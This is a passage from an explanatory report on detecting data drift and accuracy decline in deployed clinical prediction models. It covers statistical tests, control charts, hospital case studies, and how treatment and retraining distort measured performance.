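where E means the average over all such pairs. If the two groups come from the same distribution, patients are as similar across the groups as within them, and the result is zero. To judge whether a measured value could be chance, the software mixes both groups together, splits them at random many times and recalculates the MMD each time. The p-value is the share of random splits with an MMD at least as large as the real one.

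MMD doesn't identify which variable changed. It may also need a lot of data, and it can miss a change in one input when a hundred others are stable.

A team can also run these tests on the model's own outputs. For a chest X-ray classifier that looks for 14 findings, the tests then use 14 probabilities per image instead of many thousands of pixels. Kore and colleagues call this black box shift detection, because the team needs only the model's predictions, not its inner workings. The method misses any change that doesn't affect the predictions. This may be an advantage if the change is harmless, but it's a weakness if the model fails to respond to something important, such as a new disease.

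None of these methods can detect concept drift if the inputs stay the same. Suppose a new drug halves the death rate of patients with a certain set of laboratory results. The results and the predictions look the same as before, but the predicted risks are now twice as high as they should be.

### Where the cut-offs come from

The PSI comes from credit scoring. *The Population Resemblance Statistic* (2023) traces it to a 1994 text by Lewis, who named the index and popularized its cut-offs. A value below 0.1 meant no substantial change in a lender's customers, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and anything higher a substantial one. Medical users have borrowed these rules and sometimes altered them. *Metric Hub* (2026), a library of data-quality measures for medical AI, calls a shift significant above 0.2, so it would classify a PSI of 0.22 as significant when the credit-scoring rules would classify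 it as a small change.

In *Statistical Properties of Population Stability Index*, Yurdakul (2018) objects that people use the cut-offs without considering how often they cause false alarms or missed changes. Both rates depend on the number of patients and bins. If nothing has changed and the reference window is large, the PSI multiplied by the current number of patients roughly follows a chi-square distribution, with degrees of freedom equal to the number of bins minus one. With 100 patients and ten bins, the PSI will exceed 0.1 about a third of the time by chance. With 10,000 patients and three bins, a PSI of only 0.0006 is statistically significant at the 5% level.

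A hospital can get a better threshold by simulation. In the procedure Du Pisanie and colleagues describe, the hospital draws many random samples from the reference shares, each the same size as the current sample, calculates the PSI of each, and sets the threshold at the value that only 5% of them exceed. This controls false alarms, but the threshold still has no clinical meaning. A shift in lactate with a PSI of 0.12 could move many patients past a treatment cutoff if the model relies heavily on lactate, or leave every prediction almost unchanged if it doesn't. To connect a PSI threshold to patient safety, the hospital has to work out how a shift of a given size would alter predictions and decisions.

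### Why daily tests of many variables raise false alarms

When nothing has changed, a test at the 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. Clalit Health Services, an Israeli health care provider, has a model with 48 inputs. Testing each input daily at this level would produce an average of 2.4 false alarms a day, or 876 a year, if none had changed. If the inputs varied independently, 91% of days would have at least one false alarm. Real inputs are related, so false alarms tend to fall on the same days, but the expected total is the same.

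The standard correction is to divide the 5% threshold by the number of tests. With 48 inputs, the threshold for each is about 0.1%, and the chance of any false alarm on a given day is at most 5%. That still allows false alarms on up to about 18 days a year. Stricter thresholds reduce the number further, but real drift then has to be larger, or the sample bigger, to trigger an alarm.

Overlapping windows make the alarms harder to interpret. If a 14-day window moves forward one day at a time, each window shares 13 days with the one before, so a chance fluctuation can keep the alarm on for days. Seven daily alarms in a row are therefore much weaker evidence than seven alarms from windows that do not overlap.

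The team can run fewer tests by using MMD on all the inputs at once or by combining several measures into a single score. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* describes a chest X-ray monitor called CheXstray, which combines the image files' metadata, the model's predictions and compressed versions of the images into one score. A combined score is less likely to raise an alarm because one variable among many changed by chance, but after an alarm someone has to find out what changed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) argues that hospitals should treat sound statistical testing as a normal requirement.

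### The seven-hospital study in Toronto

Subasri and colleagues used the records of 143,049 patients admitted to general medical wards in Toronto between January 2010 and August 2020. Their model was a recurrent neural network with 91 inputs, including laboratory tests and imaging reports. Every 24 hours it predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within the next two weeks. They trained it on records from 2010 to 2018 and simulated its use on records from 2019 and 2020, so no clinician acted on its predictions.

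To choose a detector, the team made artificial changes to the data and tried several combinations of methods on them. MMD applied to the model's outputs did best. They then tested for real differences between patient groups or hospitals and over time.

Two of the shifts over time came from changes in how often one hospital ordered blood tests for BNP, which doctors use to detect heart failure, and D-dimer, which helps them rule out blood clots. After both changes, the model's AUROC was 0.12 lower for patients with respiratory disease. The change in BNP testing also coincided with a drop of 0.26 for patients with nervous system diseases. Some of these diagnostic groups were small, so the size of the drops is uncertain, but the results suggest that a change in ordering habits can affect some patients much more than others.

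In contrast, the detector found no shift when two hospitals upgraded their troponin test for heart muscle damage. Because the detector worked on the model's outputs, this suggests that the upgrade hardly affected the predictions, though the troponin values themselves may well have changed.

The team found no shift when it compared the whole Covid-19 pandemic period with earlier data, but with a 14-day window it found one in April 2020, during the first wave and Ontario's first lockdown. Averaging over several months had apparently hidden this short, sharp change.

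The researchers also tried two ways of limiting the damage. The first was transfer learning, in which a model trains on data from one set of hospitals and then a little more on data from the hospital that will use it. Training on all seven hospitals raised the AUROC by an average of 0.04 at both academic and community hospitals, while initial training on community hospitals alone raised it by 0.05 at the community hospitals. The gains varied a lot. For the community hospitals, the standard deviation of the 0.04 gain was also 0.04. As the team added community-hospital data in the second stage of training, the model kept getting worse at academic hospitals.

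The second approach was continual learning, in this case retraining the model on recent patients whenever the detector found drift. In the simulation, this worked better than retraining on a fixed schedule. The best version used the previous 60 days of data, a p-value threshold of 0.01 and 1,000 hospital stays per test. Longer training made the network overfit the recent data and lose what it had learned from older patients (catastrophic forgetting). According to the paper, other hospitals would need to find their own settings.

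During the pandemic, the model that was retrained when drift was detected had a higher AUROC than one that was not retrained. The reported difference of 0.44 is hard to believe and may be a misprint. AUROC can't exceed 1, so the model that was not retrained would have scored at most 0.56, close to chance, whereas the original model had scored between 0.75 and 0.87 in the main diagnostic groups. The comparison was statistically significant (p = 0.007), which supports the claim that retraining helped, but the reported size of the benefit is not reliable.

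### Chest X-rays when Covid-19 arrived

Kore and colleagues studied 239,235 chest X-rays taken between 2016 and 2020 at Trillium Health Partners, a three-site hospital system near Toronto. They compared the AUROC of their 14-finding classifier over time with the output of three drift detectors, all of which used MMD. The first detector compressed each image to 512 numbers, the second used the classifier's 14 outputs, and the third combined the two.

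The pandemic changed the X-rays in ways that were obvious to radiologists. Cloudy patches in both lungs, previously uncommon, became frequent, and fewer people came in with other illnesses. The combined detector picked up both the arrival of Covid-19 and the end of the first wave, with a delay. The classifier's average AUROC across the 14 findings barely changed over the same period.

Stable accuracy therefore doesn't rule out drift or prove that the classifier was safe to use on the new patients. Covid-19 wasn't one of the 14 findings, so the AUROC couldn't measure whether the classifier recognized it. The outcome labels came from software that extracted the same 14 findings from radiologists' reports, so a new disease might have affected the labels too. However, the study doesn't show that the drift led to wrong diagnoses.

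To find out how much drift the detectors needed, the team replaced part of an ordinary sample of 4,000 images with images from one group of patients. The combined detector noticed the change when 5% of the sample was replaced with images from patients aged 18 to 35, but it needed 30% for patients aged 65 and over. The researchers first thought that rare groups might be easier to detect, since younger patients made up only 6% of the total, but the results for inpatients and outpatients showed the opposite pattern. They couldn't explain the difference. A hospital with such a detector could notice an increase in younger patients but miss an equally large increase in older ones.

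Detection depended heavily on sample size. When the team replaced images in 500-image samples with images from male patients, the p-value never fell below 0.1. With 4,000 images, it fell below 0.05 once they had replaced 40% of the sample. A large radiology department takes 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one may need months. If the drift is harmful, many patients will have had a wrong result by then.

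In the Covid-19 experiment, the team detected drift with only 500 images per window, so the number needed depends on how different the new images are. The team didn't correct its p-values for repeated testing. This matters little for a pattern that followed a known event, but a hospital that ran the same test every week would get some false alarms.

When the researchers added patients from one hospital site, accuracy measures averaged across findings changed by less than 3%, but those for some individual findings changed more. Tracking each finding is noisy and takes a lot of attention, which is one reason the researchers favour a separate drift detector.

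### A new laboratory kit at Clalit

Clalit's 48-input model predicts whether a patient will need to stay in hospital within the next year. Clalit uses it to decide which chronically ill patients nurses should contact first. Its developers trained it on data from January 2018 to January 2019. In mid-2023, the monitoring system detected a shift in one input, the patient's last lactate dehydrogenase (LDH) value. LDH is an enzyme that damaged cells release into the blood. Clalit investigated and found that its laboratories had switched to a new LDH test kit in March 2023.

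Noori and colleagues report that the values kept moving away from the training data over the following 18 months. This is probably because the model uses each patient's most recent result, so an old value stays until the patient has another test. A reference window that moved forward every month might have missed such a slow change.

The monitoring system detected the shift within months. Checking outcomes would have taken much longer because the model predicts a year ahead, so the first patients tested with the new kit would not have had complete outcomes until March 2024.

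To estimate the damage, Clalit ran the model on past data with and without a correction for the new kit. After 18 months without a correction, nearly 10% of patients would have had a risk score that was off by more than 0.1 percentage points, and about 1% by more than a full point. LDH was one of 48 inputs and had too little influence to move most scores by more than 0.1 points. The authors note that the same shift in a more important input could have had a larger effect.

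The potential harm was also limited because Clalit used the score to set the order of nursing follow-ups, which took place every six months to two years, and not to trigger urgent treatment. The new kit could still have moved a patient near a cut-off down the list. The simulation measured changes in scores, not in care, so it doesn't show how many patients this would have affected.

### Checking whether a single image belongs

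The methods so far compare groups of patients. A radiology department may also want to know whether a particular image is a kind the model can handle. Someone might send a child's X-ray to a classifier trained on adults, for instance, and the classifier would still produce an answer. Out-of-distribution detection aims to catch such cases by measuring how far a new input lies from the training data.

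Zamzmi and colleagues, a team led by researchers at the US Food and Drug Administration, used a neural network to convert each image into a list of numbers. They averaged the lists for the training images and measured how similar each new image was to that average. The detector flagged an image if its similarity was more than three standard deviations from the mean similarity for the training images.

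| Task | Unsuitable images flagged | Suitable images passed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CT slices from the wrong viewing angle | 98.5% | 88.4% |
| Other types of image among chest X-rays | 98.4% | 99.1% |
| Children's chest X-rays among adults' | 85.4% | 85.1% |

A detector that looks reasonable can still burden staff with false flags when it screens for children's X-rays. If 4 of 100 daily X-rays come from children, the detector will flag about 3 of them and 14 of the 96 adult images, so more than four out of five flags will be false. For other types of image, such as an ultrasound scan in the X-ray stream, the same calculation gives about four true flags for every false one.

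Results also depend on how the network turns images into numbers. In the CT task, a detector based on an autoencoder, which learns by compressing and reconstructing images, flagged only 1.4% of the wrong slices. The successful version was trained on labelled examples of both right and wrong slices, so it had already seen the kind of error it was tested on. The chest X-ray detectors had no such training, which makes them a more realistic test of how well a hospital could detect an unforeseen kind of image.

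In a simulated stream of 100 images a day, the team then raised the share of wrong CT slices from at most 1% to between 3% and 5%. The three-standard-deviation rule, applied to the daily average, detected the change on the fourth day, while a cumulative-sum chart, which adds up small deviations from day to day, took two days. Neither method identifies the cause. The researchers stress that when children's X-rays were added to a stream of adult ones, the alarm alone could not show that age was the reason, because the images also differed in other ways, such as where and how staff had taken them.

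### Is most input drift harmless?

Staff who answer the alarms could fairly object that most don't matter. Clalit's new kit barely changed most patients' scores, the troponin upgrade in Toronto had no detectable effect on predictions, and the X-ray classifier's AUROC held steady through the first wave of Covid-19. Staff who investigate one harmless change after another may start to ignore the monitor, as nurses can with sepsis alerts.

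Some input drift does make predictions worse, though. Kolla and colleagues concluded that shifts in key patient characteristics contributed to the declining performance of the VA's risk score, and the changes in BNP and D-dimer testing in Toronto coincided with worse predictions for several groups of patients. So a hospital can't safely ignore input drift, but it needs a way to rank the alarms.

Hospitals could weight each input by its influence on the model, so that a smaller shift would raise an alarm for an important input than for an unimportant one. Tests on the model's outputs partly do this automatically, because an input with no influence can't change the predictions. Clalit's simulation did this more directly by measuring how far the new kit moved each patient's score.

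Du Pisanie and colleagues review a related method that banks have tried. It compares the largest relative change in any bin with a tolerance, which the bank sets lower when errors would be more costly. It can also leave out groups for whom the score doesn't affect the decision. In the lactate example, the largest relative change is 100%, because the "high" bin doubled. The method is simple, but it is too sensitive to small bins, where a few extra patients make a large relative difference.

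Another method measures how much less precise the predictions have become. Du Pisanie and colleagues show that it can indicate no substantial change even when the old and new values don't overlap. Both methods come from credit scoring, so a hospital would have to test them on its own data before relying on them.

Measuring influence is also difficult. Many teams use SHAP values, which divide each prediction among the inputs that contributed to it, but Kore and colleagues cite a growing body of statistical work that disputes this use. An input's contribution to accuracy can be misleading as well. Diagnosis codes added very little accuracy to the sepsis network built on Beth Israel's records in an ordinary test, so a monitor that weighted inputs by accuracy would have given almost no weight to the ones that later did the most damage. Before launch, a team can check how heavily a model depends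 on each input by altering one at a time, for example by setting all the diabetes codes to zero, and measuring how much the scores change.

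## Measuring accuracy as outcomes arrive

A hospital needs outcome labels to tell whether its model's predictions are wrong, because changes in the inputs can only signal that the model may be failing. The labels need to be correct, timely and representative of all the patients the model scores. Once clinicians act on the predictions, the hospital also has to account for how their treatment changes the outcomes.

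### Where outcome labels come from

The labels that are easiest to get come from the hospital's routine records, but the wait depends on the outcome being tracked. Kopanitsa (2026), in *Validation is not enough*, followed four AI systems in use at one large healthcare organization. Labels took 1 to 3 days to arrive for transfers to intensive care, 3 to 14 days for sepsis, 7 to 30 days for adverse outcomes after a scan, and 2 to 8 weeks for a confirmed diagnosis.

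The team should compare these labels with the predictions the model made at the time. If the team reruns the model on the completed record, the model may use laboratory results that arrived after the clinician saw the score. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* describes how researchers at Vanderbilt University Medical Center avoided this problem by using stored real-time predictions to check two live models, one for readmission and one for suicidal behaviour.

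If the records contain no usable label, experts can review a sample of cases. The sample should include patients without an alert, because otherwise the team can't find cases the model missed. Reviewers should not see the model's answer before giving their own, since it may influence them.

A second model can provide a rough check on more cases. If two models each give the right yes-or-no answer for 90% of images and make their errors independently, they will disagree on 18% of images. If one model's accuracy falls to 80%, they will disagree on 26%. The increase doesn't show which model got worse, but experts can focus on the images where the answers differ. However, if a new scanner causes both models to make the same errors, they may still agree on images that both get wrong.

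*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* lists other substitutes for a missing label, such as billing codes, or 30-day readmission in place of 90-day readmission. It warns that these can be noisy and become less reliable over time, so the team has to check them against real outcomes too.

### Delay and selective testing

Late labels can make recent accuracy look worse than it is. Suppose 20 of every 100 sepsis alerts are correct, but only 12 of those cases appear in the records as confirmed within a week. A team that counts every unconfirmed alert as false after a week will calculate a positive predictive value of 12%. The figure rises to 20% when the other eight confirmations arrive, but by then a new week of data is incomplete, so the latest point on the graph is always too low. The team can avoid this by waiting the same length of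 time for every patient before calculating accuracy, long enough for nearly all labels to arrive.

Selective testing is harder to correct for. Suppose 100 patients have a condition and the model raises an alert for 80 of them, a sensitivity of 80%. Doctors test everyone with an alert but only a quarter of the other patients. If they choose that quarter at random, they will find about 5 of the 20 missed cases. The records will then contain 85 cases, 80 of them with an alert, and the apparent sensitivity will be 94%.

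Because the quarter was chosen at random, the team could multiply the 5 missed cases by four to estimate the true total. In practice, doctors test the patients who worry them most, so multiplying the missed cases found by those tests would give the wrong total. Testing a small random sample of patients without alerts is therefore more useful than relying on a larger number of tests that doctors ordered for their own reasons.

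*Detecting changes in the performance of a clinical machine learning tool* (Schinkel, Boerman and colleagues, 2023) describes a model whose labels are selective in this way. The model, at Amsterdam University Medical Centers, predicts whether a blood culture, a test for bacteria in the blood, will be positive, and is meant to discourage doctors from ordering cultures for low-risk patients. Doctors could not see the predictions during the study, so every patient in it had a culture. If doctors start following the model's advice, patients it wrongly marks as low-risk may never have a culture, and its most dangerous errors would have no label.

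### Calibration can fail while AUROC holds steady

Guan and colleagues give the example of seven kidney-injury models from US veterans' hospitals, which kept their ranking while their calibration decayed. *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017) describes fitting these regression and machine-learning models to admissions from 2003 and testing them on each of the next nine years.

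*There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* reports that the AUROC of models predicting kidney injury stayed at roughly 0.75, while the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Over the same period, the share of patients with kidney injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%.

AUROC can't reveal this, because it depends only on how the model ranks patients by risk. Among 1,000 patients, a model that still uses the old risks might predict 77 kidney injuries when only 62 occur. A patient whose real risk is 8% would get a score of 10%, and might receive treatment meant for patients with a risk of at least 10%.

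Among the seven models, overestimation grew over time in the regression models but stayed small and stable in the neural network and the random forest, which combines many decision trees. The growing overestimation was strongly linked to the falling rate of kidney injury, and the differences between methods corresponded to changes in how the inputs related to the outcome. *Performance Drift of Clinical Prediction Models* (Davis, 2017) also found stable ranking and worsening calibration in models that predicted death within 30 days of admission to the veterans' hospitals. These studies used past records, so they show that the predictions became unreliable but don't show whether any veteran was harmed.

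A simple way to monitor calibration is to divide the number of observed outcomes by the number the model predicted. The Vanderbilt researchers calculated this ratio every month for their readmission model. A ratio of 1 means the predicted total is right, and a ratio below 1 means the model predicts too many events. The ratio roughly halved over a decade for EuroSCORE, a model that estimates the risk of dying in hospital during or after heart surgery. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* cites data on 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland between 2001 and 2011. At the start, 4.1% of patients died and the model predicted 5.6%, a ratio of 0.73. By the end, 2.8% died and the model predicted 7.6%, a ratio of 0.37.

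The predicted total can be correct even when individual risks are wrong, because errors can cancel out. For example, the risks may be too high for the sickest patients and too low for the healthiest. The calibration slope measures whether predicted risks are spread out correctly. It is 1 when they are and below 1 when they are too extreme. A team can also group patients by predicted risk and compare predictions with outcomes in each group. Cabanillas Silva and colleagues put the same number of patients in every group, which makes the comparison less noisy.

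Kopanitsa measured both AUROC and calibration slope in the four deployed systems, none of which changed during the study:

| System | AUROC before launch | First 6 months | Later | Slope before launch | First 6 months | Later |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, deterioration on the ward | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 1.01 | 0.88 | 0.71 |
| B, sepsis | 0.80 | 0.79 | 0.75 | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.69 |
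| C, outpatient diagnosis | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.82 | 1.02 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| D, outcome after a scan | 0.86 | 0.83 | 0.79 | 1.03 | 0.95 | 0.89 |

In systems A and B, the slope fell clearly in the first six months while the AUROC barely moved. A team that watched only AUROC would have noticed the problem later. In system D, however, the AUROC fell early too. Missing inputs and late data were more strongly associated with the falling slope than changes in patient demographics were, though this doesn't prove that they caused it. The study has a single author and doesn't name the systems, which makes the results hard for others to check.

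A hospital that uses predicted risks to plan beds also needs those risks to be accurate, not just well ranked. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested a model trained on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 on the following six years. Its AUROC rose slightly, from 0.860 to an average of 0.875, but its average daily bed error rose from 0.04 to 7.42. Some increase was to be expected because the 0.04 figure came from the model's training data.

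A model's risk estimates can become too high or too low. The calibration intercept should be zero, and a positive value usually means the model underestimates risk. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* reports an intercept of 0.321 for a model that researchers never updated, compared with 0.034 for one they retrained every week.

### Control charts and the Amsterdam model

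Accuracy varies from month to month by chance, so the team needs a rule for deciding when a bad month is worth investigating. A control chart plots accuracy over time, with a centre line at its usual average and limits on either side. Points outside the limits are unlikely to be due to chance alone.

One common version, the individuals and moving-range chart, bases its limits on the differences between consecutive points. Suppose the share of wrong predictions in five ordinary weeks is 9, 12, 8, 11 and 10%. The average is 10%, the differences are 3, 4, 3 and 1 points, and the average difference is 2.75 points. The usual limits lie 2.66 times the average difference above and below the 10% average, at about 2.7% and 17.3%. A real chart should use more than five weeks of data. A second chart plots the differences themselves to show whether the measure has become more erratic.

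Schinkel and colleagues used these charts for the Amsterdam blood-culture model between October 2021 and September 2022. The model ran in the hospital's record system without showing its predictions to doctors, and the team compared those predictions with the culture results from 3,035 emergency visits. Each month the team plotted the AUROC, the area under the precision-recall curve (which gives more weight to finding the rare positive cases) and the Brier score.

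The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome, so lower scores are better. The outcome counts as 1 for a positive culture and 0 for a negative one. For a prediction of 0.8, the squared difference is 0.04 if the culture is positive and 0.64 if it is negative.

The AUROC averaged 0.78 and the Brier score 0.10, and every accuracy measure stayed within its control limits all year, even though the patients changed. The share admitted to hospital fell below its control limit, and 10.8% of the visits involved Covid-19, which the training data did not include. The team concluded that the model was stable and needed no correction.

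However, the charts could have missed a considerable decline. Monthly AUROC ranged from 0.68 to 0.86, all within the limits, so a real fall to 0.70 in a single month would not have raised an alarm. (The paper gives a standard deviation of 0.02, which is too small for monthly values that far apart.) The range was probably wide mainly because the numbers were small. There were about 253 visits a month on average, and only about 34 had a positive culture.

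Schinkel and colleagues also take the stable Brier score as a sign of good calibration, but the score combines calibration with how well the model ranks patients by risk. A model that gave every patient the average risk of 13.4% would score about 0.116, not much worse than 0.10. To check calibration, the team would still have to compare predicted and observed rates.

To protect privacy, the software that ran the model did not store its inputs by default, so the researchers had to collect patient data from other sources. After September 2022 they could still plot accuracy but could no longer describe the patients, so they would have had little information to explain a drop in accuracy.

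### The cumulative-sum chart

An ordinary control chart judges each point separately, so it can miss a small increase in errors that lasts for weeks. A cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds the excess errors together:

S(t) = max(0, S(t−1) + x(t) − target − allowance)

x(t) is the error rate in week t, and S(t) is the running sum. The target is the error rate the team expects. The allowance is the excess the team ignores, which keeps ordinary variation from building up in the sum. The "max" keeps the sum from falling below zero, so a long run of good weeks can't cancel out a later problem.

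With a target of 10%, an allowance of 2 points and an alarm limit of 8, five weeks might look like this:

| Week | Error rate | Error rate − 10 − 2 | Sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 11% | −1 | 0 |
| 2 | 13% | +1 | 1 |
| 3 | 14% | +2 | 3 |
| 4 | 15% | +3 | 6 |
| 5 | 16% | +4 | 10 |

The sum passes 8 in week five, which triggers the alarm. The ordinary chart in the earlier example would not have triggered one, because even 16% is below its upper limit of 17.3%. For a measure that should not fall, such as sensitivity, the team reverses the formula so that it adds up shortfalls.

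A lower limit brings earlier alarms but also more false ones. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Data Drift Monitoring using Statistical Process Control* (2024) gives common settings of half a standard deviation for the allowance and four standard deviations for the limit. With about 56 predictions a week and a true error rate of 10%, chance alone gives the weekly rate a standard deviation of 4 points. The allowance of 2 in the example then fits the common setting, but the limit would be 16 instead of 8. A standard approximation gives these averages:

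| Alarm limit | Time between false alarms | Delay if the error rate rises to 14% |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 | 39 weeks | 4 to 5 weeks |
| 16 | 6.5 years | 8 weeks |

Doubling the limit makes false alarms much rarer, but errors go undetected for about four more weeks. Whether that delay is acceptable depends on how an error affects a patient and how much work a false alarm causes.

In *Detecting Performance Drift in AI Models for Medical Image Analysis*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2026) tested the method on a breast-cancer detection model, using mammograms from the Emory Breast Imaging Dataset. They simulated an abrupt change and monitored the model's "test negativity rate", which is how often its result is negative. When the change was 1.5 standard deviations of this rate, the chart detected it after an average of five days, and false alarms were an average of 293 days apart. With about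 40 examinations a day, the researchers expected almost no false alarms in a 60-day period.

If the rate were 90% with 40 examinations a day, a change of 1.5 standard deviations would be a drop of about 7 percentage points, which is not small. A smaller change would take longer to detect. For a measure that needs a biopsy result, the wait for that result adds to the five days. If a hospital ran ten independent charts with these settings, it would get a false alarm about once a month.

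### Small groups of patients

The overall error rate can hide a problem that affects only one group of patients. Suppose a tenth of patients belong to the group and their error rate rises from 10% to 30%, while the rate for other patients stays at 10%. The overall rate rises to only 12%, which equals the target plus the allowance in the example above. The excess added to the chart each week then averages zero, so the sum can reach the alarm limit only by chance.

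The team can give the group its own chart, but it will detect changes slowly because the group averages only between five and six of the 56 patients each week. The team would have to combine about ten weeks of the group's data to get a rate as precise as the overall weekly one. A chart that detects a 4-point rise in eight weeks for all patients would need about 80 weeks to detect the same rise in this group. A large rise, such as the one to 30%, would show up sooner.

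*Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI* (2025) used a CUSUM to monitor sensitivity while changing the share of patients from different subgroups. The method quickly detected lasting drops, but the simulation used 200 batches of 1,000 cases, drawn by repeatedly sampling the same dataset. A hospital may need years to see 1,000 patients from a small group. Sensitivity is also calculated only from the women who have cancer, usually a few in every thousand in routine screening.

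### Two X-ray products without outcome labels

*Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, published in September 2026, tested how much a hospital can monitor without outcome labels. The study ran two commercial chest X-ray products on 898 past images at one large NHS trust and 564 at another. Each trust kept its images and sent only summary results to a shared dashboard. Several authors work for Newton's Tree, which makes the monitoring platform.

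The platform used a risk-adjusted CUSUM chart, which allows for changes in the patient mix. For each finding, such as a mass in the chest, a logistic regression used the patient's age and sex to estimate how likely the product was to report it. The chart then tested whether the product was behaving as before or the odds of a positive result had doubled.

Suppose the regression gives this patient a 10% chance of a positive result. Doubling the odds would raise that to 18.2%, so a positive result adds ln(18.2/10), or about 0.60, to the sum, and a negative result subtracts about 0.10. For an older patient with a 40% chance, a positive result adds only 0.36 because it is less surprising. A separate chart tested whether the odds had halved. The researchers simulated 5,000 series of results in which the odds did not change, then set each alarm limit so that about 5% of the series triggered a false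 alarm.

At the first trust, most findings were stable. For one product, the charts signalled an increase in reports of one type of lung opacity and a decrease in reports of two aortic findings. For the other, they signalled an increase in reports of a mass in the centre of the chest. The researchers didn't correct for the number of charts, and if there had been 40, about two would have signalled by chance. A signal also doesn't show that a product became less accurate, since the study had no confirmed diagnoses and the charts adjusted only for age and sex.

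The second trust has no such results because the platform kept its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the researchers tried to extract the data after that. As in Amsterdam, a storage setting limited what researchers could learn. A hospital should keep predictions and monitoring data at least until the outcomes have arrived and someone has had time to investigate them.

The study also measured how often human readers accepted the AI's results. At each trust, four readers each reviewed 180 X-rays in ten sessions over three months. At the first trust, agreement started at about 72% and did not increase. At the second, the statistical model estimated a rise from about 70% to 83%, although no individual reader's chart crossed its limit.

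This could be automation bias, or the readers may have learned when the AI was right. Without confirmed diagnoses, the study could not determine which. The second trust also used junior doctors who fitted the reviews around their clinical work, while the first used mostly experienced radiographers with dedicated time. Either way, a reading by someone who has already seen the AI's answer is a poor outcome label, because the AI's measured accuracy will rise if readers begin to accept its mistakes.

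### The case for formal tests

*Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* argues that hospitals should replace occasional manual checks with formal hypothesis tests. It cites a review in which only 9% of AI-based healthcare tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration had a plan for monitoring after launch. Before running such a test, the team decides how much accuracy loss it will tolerate and how often it will accept a false alarm or a missed decline.

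The test starts from the assumption that M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ, where M₀ is the accuracy before launch, M₁ is the accuracy now and τ is the largest acceptable loss. It raises an alarm only if the data would be very unlikely under that assumption. In a large sample, τ prevents alarms about trivial differences. The team can also test M₁ against a fixed minimum, such as a sensitivity of 75%.

Detecting a drop in accuracy can require outcomes from thousands of patients. Suppose sensitivity has fallen to 65% and the hospital wants an 80% chance of detecting that it is below 75%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The hospital needs about 124 patients who have the condition. If 2% of patients have it, the hospital needs complete outcomes for about 6,200 patients. A small hospital could take a year or more to collect enough outcomes to run this test once.

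With fewer labels, the test will often miss a real decline. The paper recommends this kind of test for demonstrating sustained performance, but the test assumes the model is acceptable unless the data show otherwise, so a model is more likely to pass when there is little data. For a high-risk use, a hospital could instead require evidence that accuracy is still above the minimum.

Experts can save effort by labelling the most informative cases, for example those where the model is least certain. The analysis then has to correct for this selection, since the hardest cases would make the model look worse than it is. The tests also assume that patients within each period are independent, which may not be true during an outbreak or when one patient is admitted several times. According to the paper, how to find the subgroups where a model fails when few cases are labelled is an open problem.

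### How successful treatment lowers measured accuracy

Suppose a model flags 100 patients, 40 of whom would deteriorate without extra treatment. Doctors treat all 100 and prevent half of the deteriorations. The records then show that only 20 patients deteriorated, so the share of correct alerts appears to have fallen from 40% to 20%, although the model is as good as before and 20 patients have benefited from it.

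Other measures change as well. If the hospital also has 900 patients without an alert, and 10 of them deteriorate, the results are:

| Measure | Without treatment | With treatment |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Deteriorations among flagged patients | 40 | 20 |
| Deteriorations among other patients | 10 | 10 |
| Positive predictive value | 40% | 20% |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 67% |
| Specificity | 93.7% | 91.8% |
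| Share of patients without an alert who stay well | 98.9% | 98.9% |

Only the last measure is unaffected, because the doctors did not change how they treated patients without an alert. A control chart would signal a decline in the others, and the better the treatment worked, the larger the apparent decline would be. A hospital could then switch off a model that was helping its patients.

*Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) simulated this effect with a published health-record model. The simulation assumed that the model's alerts led clinicians to treat some additional patients and prevent some of the outcomes. The measured AUROC fell substantially as treatment became more common and more effective, although the model's real ability to predict had not changed. In another simulation, the treatment rate rose by 16 percentage points,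 and the measured positive predictive value was about 65% below its true value.

The ward and sepsis systems in Kopanitsa's study prompted staff to act, so some of their apparent decline in accuracy could be due to outcomes that staff prevented. The Amsterdam study avoided this problem by hiding the predictions from staff, but a hospital can't do that permanently if it wants patients to benefit.

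Measured accuracy can also stay high while a model harms patients. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (2023) describes a hypothetical medical centre that uses predicted survival to decide which cancer patients receive a therapy. Patients with fast-growing tumours have poor predicted survival, so the centre stops treating them, although they are the ones the therapy helps. They die sooner, as the model predicted. The survival gap between patients with fast- and slow-growing tumours widens, and the model still ranks patients well. To discover the harm, a hospital would have to look at treatments and survival as well as accuracy.

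### Retraining on outcomes the model has changed

An apparent decline may lead the team to retrain the model on recent records, which can make a useful model worse. In the example, a retrained model would predict a 20% risk of deteriorating for patients like the 100 flagged ones, which is their risk with the extra treatment. If doctors treat only patients with a predicted risk above 30%, the new model will flag none of them, the treatment will stop, and their risk will return to 40%.

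*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (2020) expresses this mathematically. The original model estimates E[Y | X], the expected outcome Y for a patient with characteristics X. The updated model estimates E[Y | X, do(ρ₀)], the expected outcome when doctors are acting on the original model's predictions, ρ₀. This would be the right quantity to estimate if the original model and the treatment it prompts stayed in place, but the update replaces the original model.

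Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated repeated retraining with records from Mount Sinai in New York and Beth Israel in Boston. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model on one period, and changed some outcomes in the next as if doctors had acted on the model's predictions. They then retrained the model and repeated the process, leaving the altered outcomes in the data.

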